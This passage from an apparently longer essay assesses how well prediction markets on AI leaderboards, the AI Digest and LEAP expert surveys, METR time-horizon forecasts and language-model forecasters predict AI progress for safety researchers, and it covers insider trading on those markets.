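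1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points and its Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,528, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). With an 11-point gap, people would prefer Carbon's answer about 51.6 per cent of the time, a difference that users would hardly notice but that determines which traders get paid.

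Both platforms use the version of the leaderboard without "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. A model can therefore rank higher by writing answers that look better.

Each of Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contracts names a single model, while Polymarket's name companies. Kalshi's model must rank first at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the contract's date, and Polymarket checks the ranking at noon. Models too close to separate statistically can share a rank. Kalshi breaks these ties by higher score, then more votes, then earlier release. If Polymarket's other tiebreakers don't settle a tie, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

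Because of these differences, Google won on Polymarket in October 2026, while all three models listed on Kalshi lost. Kalshi's listed models had also all lost in July and September. Adding up the prices of the Claude models on Kalshi would not have given the probability of an Anthropic win, because an unlisted model could come first.

Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* used Kalshi's result for the same date, except that a tie would split the payout. The table compares it with two recent markets on the other platforms.

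| Market | Earlier price | Volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, best AI at the end of 2025 | May 2025: Google 47%, OpenAI 24%, xAI 10%, Anthropic 7% | About 22,000 mana by May 2025 | A Google model led in December |
| Polymarket, best company at the end of October 2026 | 13 October: Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5%, OpenAI under 1% | $4.24 million | Google |
| Kalshi, best AI at the end of 2026 | 14 August: Anthropic 66.2%, OpenAI 14.5%, xAI 9.4% | Over $8.72 million by 14 August | Due 31 December 2026 |

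The October prices come from 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

These volumes are small by the platforms' standards. Kalshi and Polymarket together handled $53 billion of trades in July 2026, most of it on sport, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). The two monthly markets on the top model drew about $9.9 million, or one dollar in every 5,300. Polymarket's monthly volume on this question also fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026.

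Even those totals exaggerate how much thought traders gave to the race. According to Accrue, $2.7 million of the $7.5 million traded in Polymarket's November 2025 market was on the French company Mistral, whose odds finished at 0 per cent. Some of those traders were probably betting against an outsider to earn a small, nearly certain return. Kalshi's volume is overstated for a different reason. DeFi Rate counts each contract at its full value of $1, even if the buyer paid a cent for it.

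### How accurate are the AI markets?

Nobody appears to have published a calibration study of the AI questions on Polymarket or Kalshi. DeFi Rate, a site that promotes the platforms to new traders, lists results from their own data feeds, which allow a rough comparison. Google won every month on Polymarket from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. Someone who always bet on the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14. A market price is useful only if it predicts better than that rule, especially in months when the lead changes.

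Anthropic had won eight months in a row, but by 13 October 2026 traders already favoured Google by three to one. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Google launched Argon at about that time, so traders had recent news to base their bets on.

The market did badly on the change before that. A copy of the Polymarket page *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* from 12 January 2026 gives Google a 79 per cent chance and Anthropic, which won, 3.6 per cent. Dividing the probability equally among the 11 companies on the page would have given Anthropic 9 per cent. This is only one miss, and traders had put in only about $250,000 of the eventual $16.2 million by then.

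Kalshi's market for the end of 2026 may turn out similarly. In August its traders gave Anthropic about a two-in-three chance. By 24 November Google's models held the top three places on the leaderboard, and Polymarket's traders gave Google a 97 per cent chance of leading at the end of that month. In both cases traders looking several months ahead strongly favoured the company then in the lead, although the lead can change within a week when a company releases a new model.

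Research on other subjects also gives reason for modest expectations of prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which the markets' typical error was only about 3 per cent smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football, and 6 per cent smaller for film revenues. Scott Alexander replies in the post that leagues design sport to be hard to predict, so even a large improvement in forecasting looks small. His argument is sound, but it leaves open whether AI is more like football or geopolitics, where good forecasters beat a coin toss by much more.

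### Why long-dated prices are weak guides

All of those markets resolved within about a year of opening. Safety researchers often care about events five or ten years away, and the price in a market that long can be far from the probability even if every trader is well informed and rational.

Suppose an event five years away has a true probability of 20 per cent, and savings earn 5 per cent a year. A dollar saved today grows to 1.05⁵, or about $1.276, in that time. A trader who buys "yes" expects to receive $0.20 in five years, so she should pay at most 0.20/1.276 = $0.157 now. A trader who buys "no" expects $0.80 and should pay at most 0.80/1.276 = $0.627, which is equivalent to selling "yes" at $0.373. At any "yes" price between $0.157 and $0.373, neither trade has a higher expected return than a savings account, so traders have no financial reason to correct the price.

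In general, for a probability p, an interest rate r and a wait of T years, the range runs from p/(1 + r)^T to 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T. Its width is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T, which doesn't depend on p. The table shows the range for an event with a true probability of 20 per cent, again at 5 per cent interest.

| Time until the question resolves | Prices that attract no correction |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.199 to 0.203 |
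| One year | 0.190 to 0.238 |
| Five years | 0.157 to 0.373 |
| Ten years | 0.123 to 0.509 |

The problem is worst for unlikely events. If the true probability is 2 per cent and the question resolves in five years, the range runs from 0.016 to 0.232. A market could show a 20 per cent chance of some AI disaster for years even if every trader thought it was 2 per cent. Traders who expect others to move the price in the right direction soon can sometimes avoid this problem by selling early, but they are then betting on what other traders will do.

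A platform can narrow the range by paying people interest on the money they have staked, whether they win or lose. If it paid 4 per cent a year, the five-year range would shrink from 0.157–0.373 to about 0.189–0.245. At the full 5 per cent, it would shrink to the single price of 0.20.

Play money has the same problem. Nobody can put mana in a bank, but a skilled trader on Manifold can use hers in other markets that resolve next week. If she can earn 20 per cent a year that way, she needs the same return from a five-year bet, and the range in our example becomes 0.08 to 0.68. The best forecasters may therefore be the least willing to trade on distant questions. Lending traders back part of their stake would help, because they could use that mana in other markets.

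### Bets on extinction

A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out can never pay its winner, so a selfish trader will never buy "yes", even if she thinks extinction is nearly certain. The price still need not fall to zero, because anyone who bets on "no" has to wait so long to be paid. For a question about 2100, a dollar due in 74 years is worth less than 3 cents today at 5 per cent interest. Someone who is sure that humanity will survive should pay at most that much for "no", so she has no reason to bet against extinction unless the price of "yes" is above 97 cents, and almost any price could persist.

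Two people can get around this if the one who doubts the danger pays the worried one today and gets back a larger sum later if everybody is still alive. Suppose the worried person receives $100 now and promises $150 in five years. Saving the $100 would give her $127.60 by then, so the bet is worth taking only if she puts the chance of survival below 127.6/150, or 85 per cent. Accepting it thus implies that she thinks the risk of extinction within five years is above 15 per cent, though she might instead need money or not plan to pay it back. The sceptic has to trust her for five years, which is one reason strangers on an exchange can't easily trade such bets.

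### Trading on inside knowledge

Someone who works at an AI company may know a benchmark score or a release date long before the public. One forecaster who took part in both the Berkeley contest on Hypermind and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament skipped the MMLU question, among others, because he had known GPT-4's result for many months before OpenAI published it.

When he mentioned this in an online discussion, another reader objected that people with inside knowledge should trade, since a prediction market exists to produce accurate forecasts. Somebody else answered that insider trading wrongs the organisation that trusted the person with a secret, not the market, so anyone bound by a confidentiality agreement has to stay out, however much their trading would improve the forecast.

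The argument from accuracy was weak in his own case, because one entry among about sixty barely moves a median. It is stronger for a market, where one confident trader with enough money can move the price to the right answer. But the other traders lose what the insider wins, and if they expect this to keep happening, they will stop trading. Prices will then be less accurate on every question that no insider knows about.

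A more serious problem for safety is that employees can sometimes influence the outcome. An engineer who has bet that a model will be released by Friday has a reason to rush its safety tests. The public may well benefit from learning early that a company has built something dangerous, but no one can work out from a price what the employee saw, whereas the employee could describe it in a report to a regulator.

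The best-documented case of insider trading so far involves an employee of an AI company, though the alleged trades were not on AI. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used confidential data on the most searched people of 2025 to trade on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. No court has yet tested these allegations.

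The odds on his bets show how much information such a trader can add to a price. Fortune (2026) reports that he allegedly bet on the singer d4vd to be the most searched person when the market price implied a chance near zero. He also staked $937,688 against Bianca Censori, Kanye West's wife, at an average implied probability of about 85 per cent. That must have been the chance that she would not come first, because at the opposite odds the bet would have made about $5.3 million, more than four times his whole alleged profit.

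Google put Spagnuolo on leave. It said he had used a tool available to all its employees, according to Courthouse News. This suggests that many people could have made the same trades. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026) explains the legal theory that someone who gets confidential information through a position of trust may not trade on it for personal gain. National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* notes that the case may leave open whether breaking a company's confidentiality policy is enough by itself to establish liability. It also raises the question of how far American regulators can police a foreign market, since Spagnuolo lived in Switzerland and traded on Polymarket's international platform.

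OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, including Polymarket. A spokesperson said company policy forbids employees to use such information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets", according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or disclose the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades concerned its models.

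There may have been more insider trading. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. It looked for signs such as new accounts making large bets. An outsider who opened an account to bet on a rumour would look much the same, so the flags don't prove insider trading.

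The platforms say they can catch insiders. In *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, Stephanie (2026) reports that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, believes transparent trading helps expose them. The Google case partly supports him. Other Polymarket traders quickly noticed AlphaRaccoon's success, but the account had already taken its profit. Kalshi's contract on the top model also sets a threshold of $25,000 per member for each model, above which a trader can expect the exchange's attention. That would at least have made bets of Spagnuolo's size difficult.

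Identity checks vary more. Polymarket's American platform requires a legal name and a Social Security number, and its rules forbid splitting a position between accounts to avoid detection, according to *Before You Cry “Rigged,” Learn How Prediction Markets Actually Work*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X. Traders on the international platform use pseudonymous accounts. Polymarket says it looks for accounts that share a source of money or coordinate their trades.

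### Using the prices in safety work

The prices are most useful for events a few weeks away that a safety researcher doesn't follow closely. If she plans to test the leading chatbot in December and needs to arrange access now, a 97 per cent price for Google is a good reason to ask Google first. Similarly, Alexander already knows that the chance of Anthropic being worth more than OpenAI next year is neither 10 nor 90 per cent, but he checks Polymarket to learn whether it is closer to 55 or 75.

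A safety researcher can learn much less about dangerous abilities from the Arena markets, because they are about which answers people like. A model could become much better at breaking into computers without moving up a place. OpenAI didn't win any month on Polymarket between August 2025 and October 2026, yet for most of 2026 it and Anthropic were ahead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on many tests.

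Traders also put money into questions that interest investors. By 28 October 2026, they had put $6 million into a single Polymarket contract on when Anthropic would list its shares, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. That is more than they put into the whole October market on the best model. The markets on alignment research programmes use play money and have a few dozen traders each.

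If the price of a short-dated market on a model's release jumps with no news to explain it, an insider may have traded. A researcher can treat the jump as a hint but can't check it. For questions more than a year or two away, a forecasting tournament such as Metaculus is a better source. Forecasters there stake no money, so they don't give up interest on it when they assign a distant event the probability they believe.

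## The surveys of 2025 and 2026: AI Digest and LEAP

Since late 2024, AI Digest and the Forecasting Research Institute have each asked hundreds of people for numerical forecasts of AI progress. AI Digest runs its survey once a year and the institute about once a month. Many of the questions have written resolution rules and resolve within a year, so readers can check these forecasts much sooner than those in most expert surveys about AI.

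### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

AI Digest publishes explanations and demonstrations of what AI systems can do. It ran its first survey with the AI Futures Project between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, when people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who could skip any question.

AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and reviewed the results, 73 per cent said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters put the chance that such AI would have extremely bad consequences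 above 10 per cent. These views are common among AI safety researchers, so the survey is a useful test of how well that community forecasts the next year.

Respondents forecast the best score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. The median human expert reached 0.66 in eight hours.
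- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real faults and requests from Python software projects, which a model has to deal with by editing the code.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest.
- OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer-science students completed 72.4 per cent of them.
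- FrontierMath has several hundred original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days.

| Benchmark | Starting score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks many respondents ignored the trend or expected companies to keep quiet about high scores that would attract scrutiny, though only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. The survey's starting score was also out of date. A US government institute had already measured 45 per cent for OpenAI's o1, but AI Digest didn't know this while the survey was open. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which added to 45 would have given a forecast of 72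 and halved the miss.

Respondents argued that companies work hard to raise their scores on SWE-bench Verified, and that scores usually rise quickly once models pass the middle of a benchmark's scale. But their median forecast was too high. The models that Epoch AI had tested had solved 87 per cent of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of them together to score 88 per cent.

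The RE-Bench and OSWorld results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and newer, untested models might have done better. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3 per cent and later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the forecasting error. OSWorld's developers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result aren't fully comparable.

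### The effect of o3

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o3 scored roughly 24 per cent on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2 per cent. That score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier group's median was about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high. The survey's overall median of 40 per cent was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been nearly as bad as the Berkeley contest's first forecast for MATH.

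Part of the later group's error came from the o3 score. OpenAI had run that test, and when Epoch AI ran its own, o3 scored at most 18.7 per cent. Epoch AI also supplied the final result, so respondents started from OpenAI's figure but were forecasting the result of a stricter test.

### Revenue, public concern and risk levels

Respondents predicted AI's effects outside the benchmarks less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

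As with Cybench, AI Digest had supplied an old baseline. It gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure was from August 2024, and the actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $21.8 billion, so the old figure explains about 40 per cent of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in a year, which very few people had expected, even in a group this confident about AI.

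They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly poll, but the share rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. The people most worried about AI overestimated how quickly others would come to share their concern, which matters for safety researchers whose plans depend on public alarm.

The last group of questions concerned the levels of risk that OpenAI assigns to its own models before it adds safeguards. Respondents gave the probability that each level would rise:

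| Risk | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not resolved |

OpenAI rewrote its risk framework in April 2025 and dropped persuasion. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the weapons question to have no clear answer either, because the new framework defined that category differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard of meaningfully helping people with only basic training. Including the weapons question raises the median forecasts' average Brier score from 0.14 to 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 per cent on all three resolved questions.

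Some respondents also gave 80 per cent credible intervals for the numerical questions. About 77 per cent of these intervals contained the result, close to the ideal of 80, although only 58 per cent of those for revenue did. Fewer than two in five respondents gave an interval on any question, and there were only seven outcomes, so the 900 or so intervals are much weaker evidence of calibration than one would expect from their number.

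*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of predictions that people volunteered in public, with a verdict on each, found that most of those about 2025 overestimated progress. One person predicted a score of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, and the best model got 37.2. People who expect dramatic progress are more likely to announce it, so a collection like this is a poor guide to what the field expects. AI Digest's respondents were also self-selected, but they were all asked the same questions.

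### Did short timelines help?

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score across the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others. Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

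The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that they were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. But people who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so accuracy on benchmarks gives no reason to prefer the earlier date. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise fast and still think that benchmarks leave out much of what a job involves.

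Several people known for short timelines did well. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third. Among the AI Futures Project staff who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 respondents who answered before o3. The staff gained most on Cybench, where they expected faster progress than the median respondent, and on public concern, where they expected less change. They did worst on questions about software and machine-learning research, where they expected too much progress. Lifland took part anonymously because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method.

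### Were these forecasts better than those of 2022?

AI Digest's medians were only slightly more accurate than the Berkeley contest's in percentage points, although they look much better. On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the 2025 medians missed by an average of 10 points. The Berkeley crowd's first-year forecasts missed by 13.5, or only 5.5 if MATH is left out.

The improvement is clearer when we compare the progress people expected with the progress that occurred. The Berkeley crowd expected MATH scores to rise by about 6 points, which was about an eighth of the actual 43-point gain. On Cybench, AI Digest's worst case, the median respondent expected more than half of the gain.

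A shorter horizon can't explain this. Entrants to the Berkeley contest could revise their forecasts until nine months before the first answers were due, while AI Digest's survey closed more than eleven months before its own.

The respondents' expertise may be part of the explanation, since most had worked on or studied AI. But Lifland knew the subject well in 2021 and was still far off on MATH. By late 2024, forecasters had also seen models go from failing to nearly perfect on several benchmarks, so a forecast that OSWorld scores would more than double in a year no longer seemed reckless. Metaculus users reached similar answers in the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which copied the questions. Only three to five people forecast each one, and their combined forecast for Cybench was 62.3 per cent.

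The starting scores probably mattered more. Forecasters have no trend to extend when no model can do a benchmark, as with MATH in 2021, but three of the five benchmarks in 2025 already had scores between 24 and 55 per cent. FrontierMath was almost an experiment on this, because its record jumped while the survey was open. The median respondent missed by about 30 points when the record was 2 per cent, and by about 10 when it was 24. The rest of the apparent accuracy was luck, because the two groups happened to average to within a point of the answer.

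A safety researcher can therefore give some weight to forecasts for abilities that models already have in part, but little to a median forecast, even a confident one, for an ability on which every model still scores near zero. Unfortunately, models score near zero at first on many of the most dangerous abilities.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. They asked about benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and uplift (how much faster people work with AI's help). The forecasts cover all of 2026, so they can't be fully graded until the year ends.

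Cotra published a separate set of forecasts that January and has already graded some of them. For each of five kinds of task, she chose an easier one that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 per cent chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

| | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
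| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not done |
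| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, but her tally alone doesn't show this. She counted between two and four of the ten tasks as achieved when about 60 per cent of the forecast period had passed. Her own probabilities imply an expected 3.7 by that point, if each task was equally likely to be achieved at any time in the period. Her conclusion depends on how decisively AI systems had succeeded at some tasks, above all in mathematics, where several systems got full marks at the Olympiad and agents had settled more than a dozen open questions.

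The grading was also fairly informal. Cotra relied heavily on two language models to search for evidence, and they sometimes gave conflicting answers. For the journal paper, she had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, but readers objected that AI agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper.

Her forecast of how long a programming task AI could complete had become outdated much faster. By early March, her predictions about software engineering already seemed much too conservative, according to an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

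### METR's time horizon as something to forecast

Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and her software forecast used one of its measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

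The calculation, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 0.8, and it is always much shorter. Suppose a model's 50 per cent horizon is 16 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is 3.1 hours. Then β is about 0.84, and the model should complete a one-hour task about 91 per cent of the time.

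The time horizon is useful to forecasters because it has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score, and has grown fairly steadily. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster can extend that trend and then consider whether the pace will change.

The measure stops working when METR runs out of long tasks. In 2025, when the record was 2 hours 17 minutes, the Manifold market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) had 13 traders. They gave a 30 per cent chance to 16 hours or more, split between a band from 16 to 24 hours and one above 24. By May 2026 METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so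 nobody could be confident which band was right. METR also skips some models because it lacks the staff to test them all.

The AI Futures Project has suggested uplift, the speedup from AI, as an alternative for predicting when AI will be able to automate programming. Its simple model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) subtracts 1 from the speedup, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the present speedup at 2, which makes the remainder 1. He treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while employees in an Anthropic survey estimated the speedup at 4 on average.

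Those two figures leave remainders of 0.04 and 3, which are more than six doublings apart. Uplift may be closer than any time horizon to what safety researchers want to know, but people can't yet agree on its current value, and a forecasting question about it would be very hard to resolve.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts who answer a new survey each month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three surveys, or waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

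LEAP uses "expert" broadly. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025, of whom 97 worked on policy at think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. That mix suits questions about jobs and regulation. It seems less suited to questions about how well models will write code next year, because more than three quarters of the experts come from outside academic computer science.

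Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can distinguish changes in their opinions from changes in who is on the panel. In the first wave and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI's importance can't be measured to two decimal places, but the averages show which way opinion is moving.

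The panel's best-known early result needed correcting. The Forecasting Research Institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. It then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a forecaster could be certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. After readers pointed this out, the institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

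### Where events have overtaken the panel

In November and December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

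That is probably right, but the score is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark's problems change every quarter, and this set had only 15 hard ones, so 33 per cent is five problems solved and 14 per cent is about two. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. A reader of the institute's post added that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by at least one AI from three to five.

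However, the question was about the best score on any problem set, so one lucky result is enough to settle it, and the institute says the answer will be at least 33 per cent. The experts should have allowed for luck, because when many models each attempt a small number of problems, the highest score will usually overstate the ability of the model that gets it.

The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon are a stronger test. On 20 April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the institute asked what it would be by the end of the year. The answers are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

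| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

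The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours matches METR's original long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, counted from April. But METR had reported in January that the 50 per cent horizon had been doubling about every three months since 2024. The experts' date for eight hours is harder to defend, because going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only a little over one doubling, and their median date for reaching 8 was 2030. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or some may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

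Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on both questions, the reverse of the result in the institute's 2022 tournament. They may have learned from being too cautious then. But LEAP's experts also include many more economists and policy researchers than the 2022 group did, so the reversal doesn't show that AI specialists are now more cautious than superforecasters.

### The panel's long-range forecasts

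In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. AGI here meant a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' forecasts imply an unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 of about 40 per cent (80 per cent times 50 per cent).

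AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. That standard is, if anything, harder to meet than the other survey's, so the 20-year gap between the two must come mostly from differences in who answered. A funder who consults only one of the surveys is therefore choosing which community's forecasts to rely on.

A month later the institute asked about risk in two of its scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2 per cent after slow progress and 10 per cent after rapid progress.

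This makes the state of AI in 2030 unusually informative to forecast. If someone accepts those two figures and gives the rapid scenario a 25 per cent chance, her overall estimate of the risk is 4 per cent. By the formula from *Conditional Trees*, learning which scenario came true would remove about 8 per cent of her uncertainty about the catastrophe, more than twice what the sceptical superforecasters in that study expected from the best question resolving in 2030. The 25 per cent is only an assumption, and the institute's scenarios each combine so many abilities that AI in 2030 may match neither.

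The panel gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 per cent. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Many respondents expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

The latest published wave, from June and July 2026, was about benefits, and the experts expected large ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* puts their median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Rapid progress is thus the scenario with both the highest risk and the greatest gains, so a government needs more than a forecast of rapid progress to decide whether to slow AI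 down.

One of the panel's policy questions nearly resolved soon after the survey. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the order didn't count and the question stayed open. For safety researchers, the order was still evidence that a government would intervene.

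## Language models as forecasters of AI progress and of research results

Human forecasts take a lot of skilled people's time. A LEAP survey takes about 250 hours if every expert answers it. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for its forecast of the 2026 MATH score. Because forecasts require this much time and money, organisers ask few questions, and hardly anyone commissions a forecast about which of two safety projects to start.

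Language models make forecasts much cheaper. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, so the fee charged by the forecasting group Samotsvety would have bought about 300 of them. The system gave a 7 per cent chance. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 per cent and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent, though all three could be wrong in the same way.

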